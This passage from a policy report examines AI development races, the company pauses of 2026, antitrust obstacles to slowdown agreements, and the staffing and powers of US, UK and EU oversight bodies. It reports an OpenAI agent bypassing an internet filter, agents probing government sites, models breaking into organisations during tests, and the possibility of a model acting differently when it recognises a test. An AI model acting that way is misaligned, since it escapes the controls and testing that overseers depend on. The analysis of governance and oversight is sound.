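If g is 1 and F is 4, the chance of detection, q, has to be at least 25%. The 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* includes a similar mechanism, in which a team that ignores safety may be found out and then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. Embedded evaluators would raise q, and legal penalties would raise F.

Recursive self-improvement has the opposite effect because it raises g. Rodriguez says that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI did all of its research, the same pause could put the company several months behind. If g rises from 1 to 3 while F stays at 4, the necessary chance of detection rises from 25% to 75%, and once g is above 4, even certain detection is not enough.

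The inequality can be used to check whether an existing agreement survives, but it is less useful for explaining how one begins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that choose their speed of development at every moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and although both companies would be better off pacing, neither can bring it about alone.

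In one of their examples from this middle range, if a leader slowed down, its rival would ignore this and catch up, and the leader would start racing again. The leader would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and this small difference is enough to keep it from slowing down. If it expected the rival to pace as well, slowing down would be more profitable. The model also assumes that all companies know the size of the risk, but companies disagree about it. One that thinks AI is fairly safe will race in situations where one that sees more danger would willingly pace.

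Pacing is harder to sustain when models are hidden, because a company can build up a lead with unreleased models before anyone else notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing may then survive only if companies deploy models soon after building them. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, slow detection can produce a race that neither company ever leaves and that is certain to end in disaster. Faster detection does not always help there, because when companies trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

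Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find the opposite. The results differ because of what developers can do with the information. A developer that learns a rival is close is only tempted to cut its precautions if it has no other response, but the knowledge is useful if it can hold the rival to a bargain. In November, OpenAI published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that the company considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Companies could use such figures to check on each other if they had an agreement, but without one, competitors mainly learn how far they have to go to catch up.

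### How much one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together. The paper models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen it to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%.

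If one laboratory alone adopts the common rule's pace, the other two slow down only partly, cutting the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule achieves. Milder restraint by one laboratory achieves a similarly small share of the reduction from an equally strict common rule.

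Each laboratory races because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, with the other two bearing the rest, and because it hopes to take the commercial prize from them. A racing laboratory would accept one more month of delay only if that reduced the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. More competitors make this worse, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five.

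These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the commercial contest to produce that share. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but this is a reduction of only 21 percentage points instead of 69. His result about restraint by one company also depends on the size of the prize, and near the racing speed, rivals can respond to that restraint by speeding up.

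Amodei has a more hopeful account, which he calls the race to the top. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. This seems believable for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk analysis. When Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Altman pledged to do the same. Delaying for months is a much bigger sacrifice. Amodei also admits to a tension in his strategy, which works best for the leading company even though staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

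### The pauses of 2026

Two of the leading companies did hold back in 2026 without waiting for the others.

OpenAI was the first to pause. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that works by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The pause came after the attack on Hugging Face, and Rodriguez also connects it with the discovery that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, although Rodriguez says the outside testers had told the company that they could not tell whether it was safe.

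OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around the company's internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. In November, OpenAI said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

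On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

In its second pause, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more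 than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another. It will also test a 14-day waiting period before new models help build their successors. But smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. On 9 November, Anthropic also announced two upgraded models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

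| Pause | Length | Trigger | What went on or came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability | Astra, from 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | Until it had more safeguards | An agent evading internet controls, or probes of government sites | Pause covered only the most capable models; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
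| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Followed break-ins during tests | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | None, by its own account | Smaller research projects; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

A strict prisoner's dilemma would rule out these pauses, so the companies are less trapped than that model implies. The pauses also lend some support to Sacks's view that self-interest is enough, since three of the four came after embarrassing incidents. But the pauses with known lengths lasted weeks, while Amodei thinks safety needs a year or two. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

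A company can expect to spare about six weeks at most. Amodei calls that "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve the lead of a company three months ahead if its rivals carried on as before.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Companies' safety frameworks also account for competition. A 2025 clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival doesn't apply similar ones. The reasoning is that one company's caution does little good when an equally dangerous product is already on the market.

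The clause can serve as a loophole, but it also resembles the strategy that sustains cooperation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each company holds back as long as the other does and races once the other has stopped. A competitor has less to gain from cutting corners if it knows OpenAI will do the same. But the threat works only if both sides can see who is cutting corners, and OpenAI says it often can't. A company that wrongly suspects its rival could relax its own safeguards, and the rival could then cite that as a reason to relax its own. The clause also does nothing to help restore stricter standards.

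Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

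This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. It also means the pledge failed under the conditions it was meant to withstand, because a company with a large lead could pause without a pledge and lose little. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, even though by Amodei's account its American competitors were only a few months away. The decision reflects well on Anthropic's management in November, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under new management or when it badly needed money.

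### Why they do not simply agree

Developers could avoid the disadvantages of slowing down alone by slowing down together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

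Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their coordinated pausing scheme. Developers could take part voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire one auditor to test all of their models, or pause because the law requires it. They identify antitrust law as a major obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide by itself to release a weaker model later, but if several agree to do so while charging the same subscription price, customers can accuse them of forming a cartel.

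Amodei therefore asked in September for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the idea within hours. The next day, Sacks refused to support it. In the post that Townhall reprinted, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

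Following that advice could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sacks does not enforce that law, so his encouragement does not protect the companies from it. Five days after his post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers filed in federal court in Northern California and claim that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*. They also cite the July staff letter as an early sign of coordination.

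The suit's claims are only allegations, and several executives praising the same essay may fall well short of a contract. But the suit gives the executives' lawyers a good reason to keep them from discussing the pace of AI development with each other.

The officials who enforce the law were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, 15 September). By 7 October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration called their bid "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among today's leaders could also freeze their lead over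 smaller competitors.

Sacks's own alternative is product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that the European Union was taking the same approach, with strict liability rules due to start on 9 December. Liability reduces what a company gains by racing, and it doesn't require competitors to reach an agreement. It works best for harm a company could afford to pay for, and it is a weak deterrent against a disaster big enough to bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.

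Existing law also leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standard-setting get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. He thinks regulators can distinguish safety and pacing standards from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies would face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a model than on when to train the next one. The White House accord of September was roughly this kind of agreement, with regular meetings on safety standards but no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the race as fast as before. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of the problem, because rivals would not need to make an agreement with each other.

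### The American lead over China

A law that bound every American company would still leave Chinese ones free to carry on. Trump gives this as his reason for refusing a slowdown. The US is "leading China on AI", he told reporters, "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way" (quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*).

The size of the lead determines how much time it allows. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones. Benchmarks also show a clear gap, of about 12 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at the end of September with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best of the models with freely downloadable weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The comparison relies partly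 on Xiaomi's own claim, and index points do not convert neatly into months.

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese companies. If the American companies work at half speed for a year while the Chinese companies continue as before, the lead shrinks to three months. If the American companies stop completely for that year, they end up three months behind. This is a strong argument against a long pause in one country, but a weaker one against pacing.

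Supporters of pacing reply that the United States can protect its lead by restricting China's supply of chips. Amodei calls for both a slowdown and "holding the line on export controls". If the controls slowed Chinese developers to three quarters of their former speed, the American lead in the half-speed example would shrink to six months instead of three, and a full year's stop would leave the two countries level. Controls do not guarantee a slowdown of that size. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly with a fraction of the computing power.

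The controls have also been less firm than the talk of winning implies. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres.

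Congress may go further. Under the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A government that refuses to slow down in order to stay ahead of China gives up part of its lead when it approves chip sales to Chinese companies.

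Export controls make it harder to get China to agree to a shared slowdown. Beijing dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei's plan would have China restrain itself while America keeps its lead and its best chips. The two governments did agree in September to hold talks on AI.

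*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the idea that racing serves a country's interests, arguing that it makes catastrophe more likely for the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than people expect, and that racing encourages the opponent to race. If this is right, Washington and Beijing are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain from slowing down regardless of what the other did. The argument is more convincing for risks that threaten the country that builds AI first, such as losing control of it. The people who most want to race tend to worry more that a rival will use a safe and powerful AI against them, and the argument is less convincing for that risk.

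Any agreement would also have to allow for the time it takes to detect cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries agree to halt capabilities development, but the one that is behind secretly continues. The leader's lead shrinks until it detects the cheating and organises a response. If the follower gains a month of progress for each month of cheating, a six-month lead is gone when detection takes four months and restarting takes two. Half of a 12-month lead would remain, so a country that wants such an agreement has a reason to make it while it is well ahead.

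## What regulators know and how they learn it

A regulator can hold companies to its rules only if it notices violations in time, just as a country must catch cheating in time to hold another to an agreement. The companies have most of the evidence. A developer knows what data and how much compute went into a model and how the model did on every test, including unpublished ones. It can keep records of what its agents did at each step, and it works with models that nobody outside the company has seen.

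Someone with access only to the released product can send it prompts and read the answers. This can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is a poor way to prove the opposite. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction f of cases and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − f)^n, which stays above 5% as long as f is below roughly

3/n

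After 600 clean trials, a model could still misbehave in 0.5% of cases, or 5,000 times a day in a product with a million daily uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean trials. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the trials resemble real use and the model does not act differently when it recognises a test.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is right, but the agent may have made a huge mistake on the way, which only a record of every step would show. He told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

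How much a regulator has to know depends on the rule it enforces.

| Rule | What the regulator must find out | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether the document exists | The company's website |
| Follow the framework | Which tests the company ran and what managers decided | Internal records and staff |
| Release nothing above a capability threshold | What the model can do without its safeguards | Tests of the unreleased model |
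| Develop no faster than an agreed pace | How far unreleased models have come, and on how much compute | Training records and data centres |

If a legislature passes a rule from the bottom of this table but gives the regulator only the access needed for rules at the top, it has to trust the companies on whatever the regulator can't check.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone may not be enough. Developers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no law requires them to disclose these as decisions. One company could test for a week and another for three months, and both could report the same clean result. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. This would help a regulator compare companies, but it wouldn't ensure that the choices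 they disclose are good ones.

### Staff, money and powers

The American government has the smallest of the three main testing bodies, although most of the leading developers are American. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order of 29 September that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

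The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed at a House hearing that it could use more. He said people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector, so he wants to recruit them for "tours of duty".

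The centre has problems besides money. It hired a director in April, and the administration fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had instructions to report informally to a White House office. In October, The Information reported that three senior officials would move there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs.

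Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that the president's attention will bring the centre more money. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening as long as the evaluations stay secret.

CAISI cannot block a model, but other parts of the government can, as they did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that those restrictions ended after informal negotiations. The government therefore has a blunt way to stop a release and a very small staff to advise it on when to do so.

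Britain has the staff to oversee frontier AI but lacks the powers. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "priority access to top models". Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind, with about £66 million a year, roughly eight times what CAISSI gets. In October, the government promised it another £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the Budget also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate rogue agents.

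But the institute is a research organisation inside a ministry. It cannot demand a model or forbid a release, so it depends on good relations with the developers. The government's ties to these companies can be close. In another part of the October package, it is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory does not regulate either company, but ministers who accept such gifts may hesitate to pass a law that the donors dislike.

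The European Union has the opposite problem from Britain. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to models but has few people to study them. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish site Dagens PS, reports a total staff of about 145, with about 35 working on the most capable models, and puts the likely need at more than 150. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, from the Croatian site tportal, cites Politico in giving 37 for the responsible unit, while *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an expansion by 38 people. That is almost the size of the existing unit, so the figure may refer to the same people rather than to new staff.

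Low salaries for officials also slow the EU's hiring. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, while it was preparing to enforce the law. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a veteran official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66m a year, plus £120m promised | $10m a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
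| People | Over 100 technical staff | Very small; no permanent director | About 145, some 35 to 37 of them on the most capable models |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it |
| Power over releases | None | None of its own | Can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer |

### Testing by agreement

Britain and America get most of their information about unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026, the American centre, CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

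Developers often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A filter that refuses questions about weapons would hide how much the model knows, and testers need to find out what a user could get from it by breaking the filter or stealing the weights. Specialists from other agencies take part through a task force. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, which matters because testing whether a model can help with nuclear weapons requires questions and answers that a private company should not hold. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre is also working with OpenMined, a non-profit, to develop ways of evaluating AI without exposing confidential data. If those methods work, companies will have one less reason to refuse deeper access.

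The government can also have the private sector build its tests. In October, Scale AI, a company that makes data and evaluations, published a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. They concern procedures that could produce either useful or harmful materials, whereas older benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests.

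Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered about half correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, was surprised that models still answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. She had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A regulator would want to know this before relying on a company's claim that its model refuses dangerous requests.

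Scale keeps the questions secret, because models learn tests that circulate widely and then score well without being any safer. Secrecy lets the government trust the results more but makes them harder for anyone else to check. Scale's independence is also in question, because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025 and competes with the developers whose models Scale tests. Scale replies that the government chose the subject and will make the final judgement, but a government that cannot build such tests will also struggle to judge them.

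The greatest weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can release the model without acting on the results. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", and OpenAI, for example, released Astra despite outside testers' doubts. A voluntary tester who criticises a company too loudly also risks losing access to its next model. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn wonders what role remains for government testing as companies build up their own evaluation teams and hire outside firms.

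### Promises without an inspector

The agreements grew out of commitments the White House obtained from seven companies in 2023. Those commitments offer the best evidence on whether companies do what they promise. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The eight commitments covered testing before release, system security and public trust, and were to last until regulation on the same matters took effect.

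The first seven companies' promises applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so they didn't cover a new model that only matched the best existing one. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which extended the promises to improvements by companies behind the frontier.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

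A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since it has good reasons to keep its defences secret from thieves. The method also favours companies that publish a lot over those that do careful work quietly. But the commitments were public promises, made to reassure people who could not look inside the companies, and most of those people learned nothing about how the weights were protected. An inspector with confidential access could have told a secretive company from a careless one, but the White House had not arranged for any inspectors.

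The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness so far, because the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies carry it out.

### Reports to the states

California and New York have turned some of these promises into law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to provide four things:

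- a published safety framework for catastrophic risks;
- a public report with each new frontier model, including a summary of the risk assessment and of any outside evaluators' part in it;
- summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- reports of critical safety incidents to the same office, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

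SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company for each violation, such as lying about its risks or not following its own framework. Before the law, a company that ignored its framework risked only bad publicity.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. It applies from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

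These laws give officials information they would not otherwise get. The duty to report on internal models is especially useful, because AI that speeds up AI research may never go on sale. The laws also have three limits. The company writes its own framework, so it can comply by setting an easy standard and meeting it. The company also decides initially whether something counts as an incident. Finally, an emergency-management office can read a report about a misbehaving agent, but it has no laboratory to check the report and no power to hold back the model.

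The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. If hiding an incident saves the company more than $1 million, the fine will not deter it even when it is sure to be caught. The law therefore relies on other consequences of lying, such as losing customers, staff or lawsuits. Illinois and California are adding independent auditors or verifiers, who could check more than the companies choose to report.

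Congress has a stronger tool, the subpoena, with which it can compel a company to produce documents and testimony about a single incident. Democrats won both chambers in November and have indicated that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. A new cross-party AI caucus in the House also plans to help establish what caused AI failures, using its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. Neither replaces regular reporting, because a subpoena is useful only if Congress already knows that something happened, and a caucus that relies on friendly contacts will hear mostly from people who want to talk.

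### Europe's binding duties

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it lets the regulator check what companies report. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These extra duties apply even if the model is published under an open licence, as the news site Arab48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

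The EU combines binding duties under its AI Act with cooperation on the details of compliance. Outside experts consulted companies and other groups to draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to comply and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in their own way that they do.

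The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes supervision in the meantime as "very cooperative". He gives the industry's view, but it fits the plan to give companies a year to prepare.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documentation, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can examine a model before release. If it finds serious grounds to suspect a systemic risk, it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

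The office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

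The second set is itself evidence about compliance. A year after publication became a legal duty, more than 30 companies had not published the summary. Some of them presumably had older models still covered by a transitional period. The law was binding but not enforced, and many of these companies disclosed about as little under it as they had under the voluntary commitments.

If a company's answers are not good enough, the office can run its own evaluation. It can also interview staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These methods can help officials learn what a company left out of its answers. A 60-member scientific panel and a new lead scientific adviser give the office expertise that its own staff may lack.

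It is doubtful that three dozen people can use all this. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against putting all resources into cyberattacks and loss of control and neglecting other risks. With so few staff, the office can hardly avoid choosing among risks. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, sees a risk that Washington will treat enforcement as an attack on American business, which could make the Commission reluctant to use its strongest powers.

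The powers also have a geographical limit. Shutting a company out of the European market hurts it if it wants to sell its model there, but has little effect if it uses the model only in its own laboratory in California. Martino Lena adds that providers have used their own criteria to partly define the concepts the office enforces, including "frontier" itself. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would help officials see what companies are doing without giving them more power to forbid it.

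### Evidence first or rules first?

The quality of this information matters to the dispute over when to regulate. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 18 other researchers argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce more evidence where little exists, for instance through more disclosure by companies and protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. A rule written without good evidence may regulate the wrong thing. A limit on training compute, for example, will miss a model that becomes dangerous through better methods on fewer chips.

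Someone must also decide when the evidence is good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, lead the forming of a consensus. Its attendees have the expertise, but many of them work for the companies that governments want to regulate.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is irreplaceable but worry that opponents of regulation will demand too much of it. A very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. It also favours whoever holds the evidence. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is imperfect because those industries disputed harms that independent scientists had largely established, while researchers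 still disagree about the most extreme dangers of AI. But AI companies have even more control over the evidence, since outsiders could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission.

The two groups agree that the first step is to gather more evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws that would help do this, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more. The groups disagree about what governments should do about a serious risk while the evidence is still coming in.

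A small illustrative calculation helps to locate it. Let p be the chance that a risk is real, H the harm it would cause, and C the cost of a rule against it. Waiting for evidence saves C if the risk turns out to be imaginary. But if the risk is real, the harm may strike before the evidence arrives, with probability h. A rule passed now would prevent only a share w of that harm, because its authors know so little. Waiting is better as long as

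p·h·w·H < (1 − p)·C

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a risk is real, and the harm would be 100 times as costly as the rule meant to prevent it. If an early rule would work perfectly, waiting for more evidence makes sense only when the chance of acting too late is below 9%. If the rule would prevent just a third of the harm, that limit rises to 27%. Bommasani and colleagues' argument implies that an early rule would prevent little of the harm. Casper and colleagues' argument implies that the chance of acting too late is high, and that companies can raise it by withholding what they know. Mandatory disclosure gives regulators evidence sooner and makes the eventual rule better. It also costs far less than stopping a model, which helps explain why people who disagree about other regulations can support it.

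Ramzanali and Lenhart object that both groups largely assume a competent agency will be there to use the evidence. They borrow the programmers' idea of technical debt, the shortcuts in old code that make every later change harder, and argue that American technology law has built up "regulatory debt" in the same way. Congress wrote principles of data protection into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies, then passed narrow laws in response to individual scandals. One of these laws protects video-rental records, because a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee.

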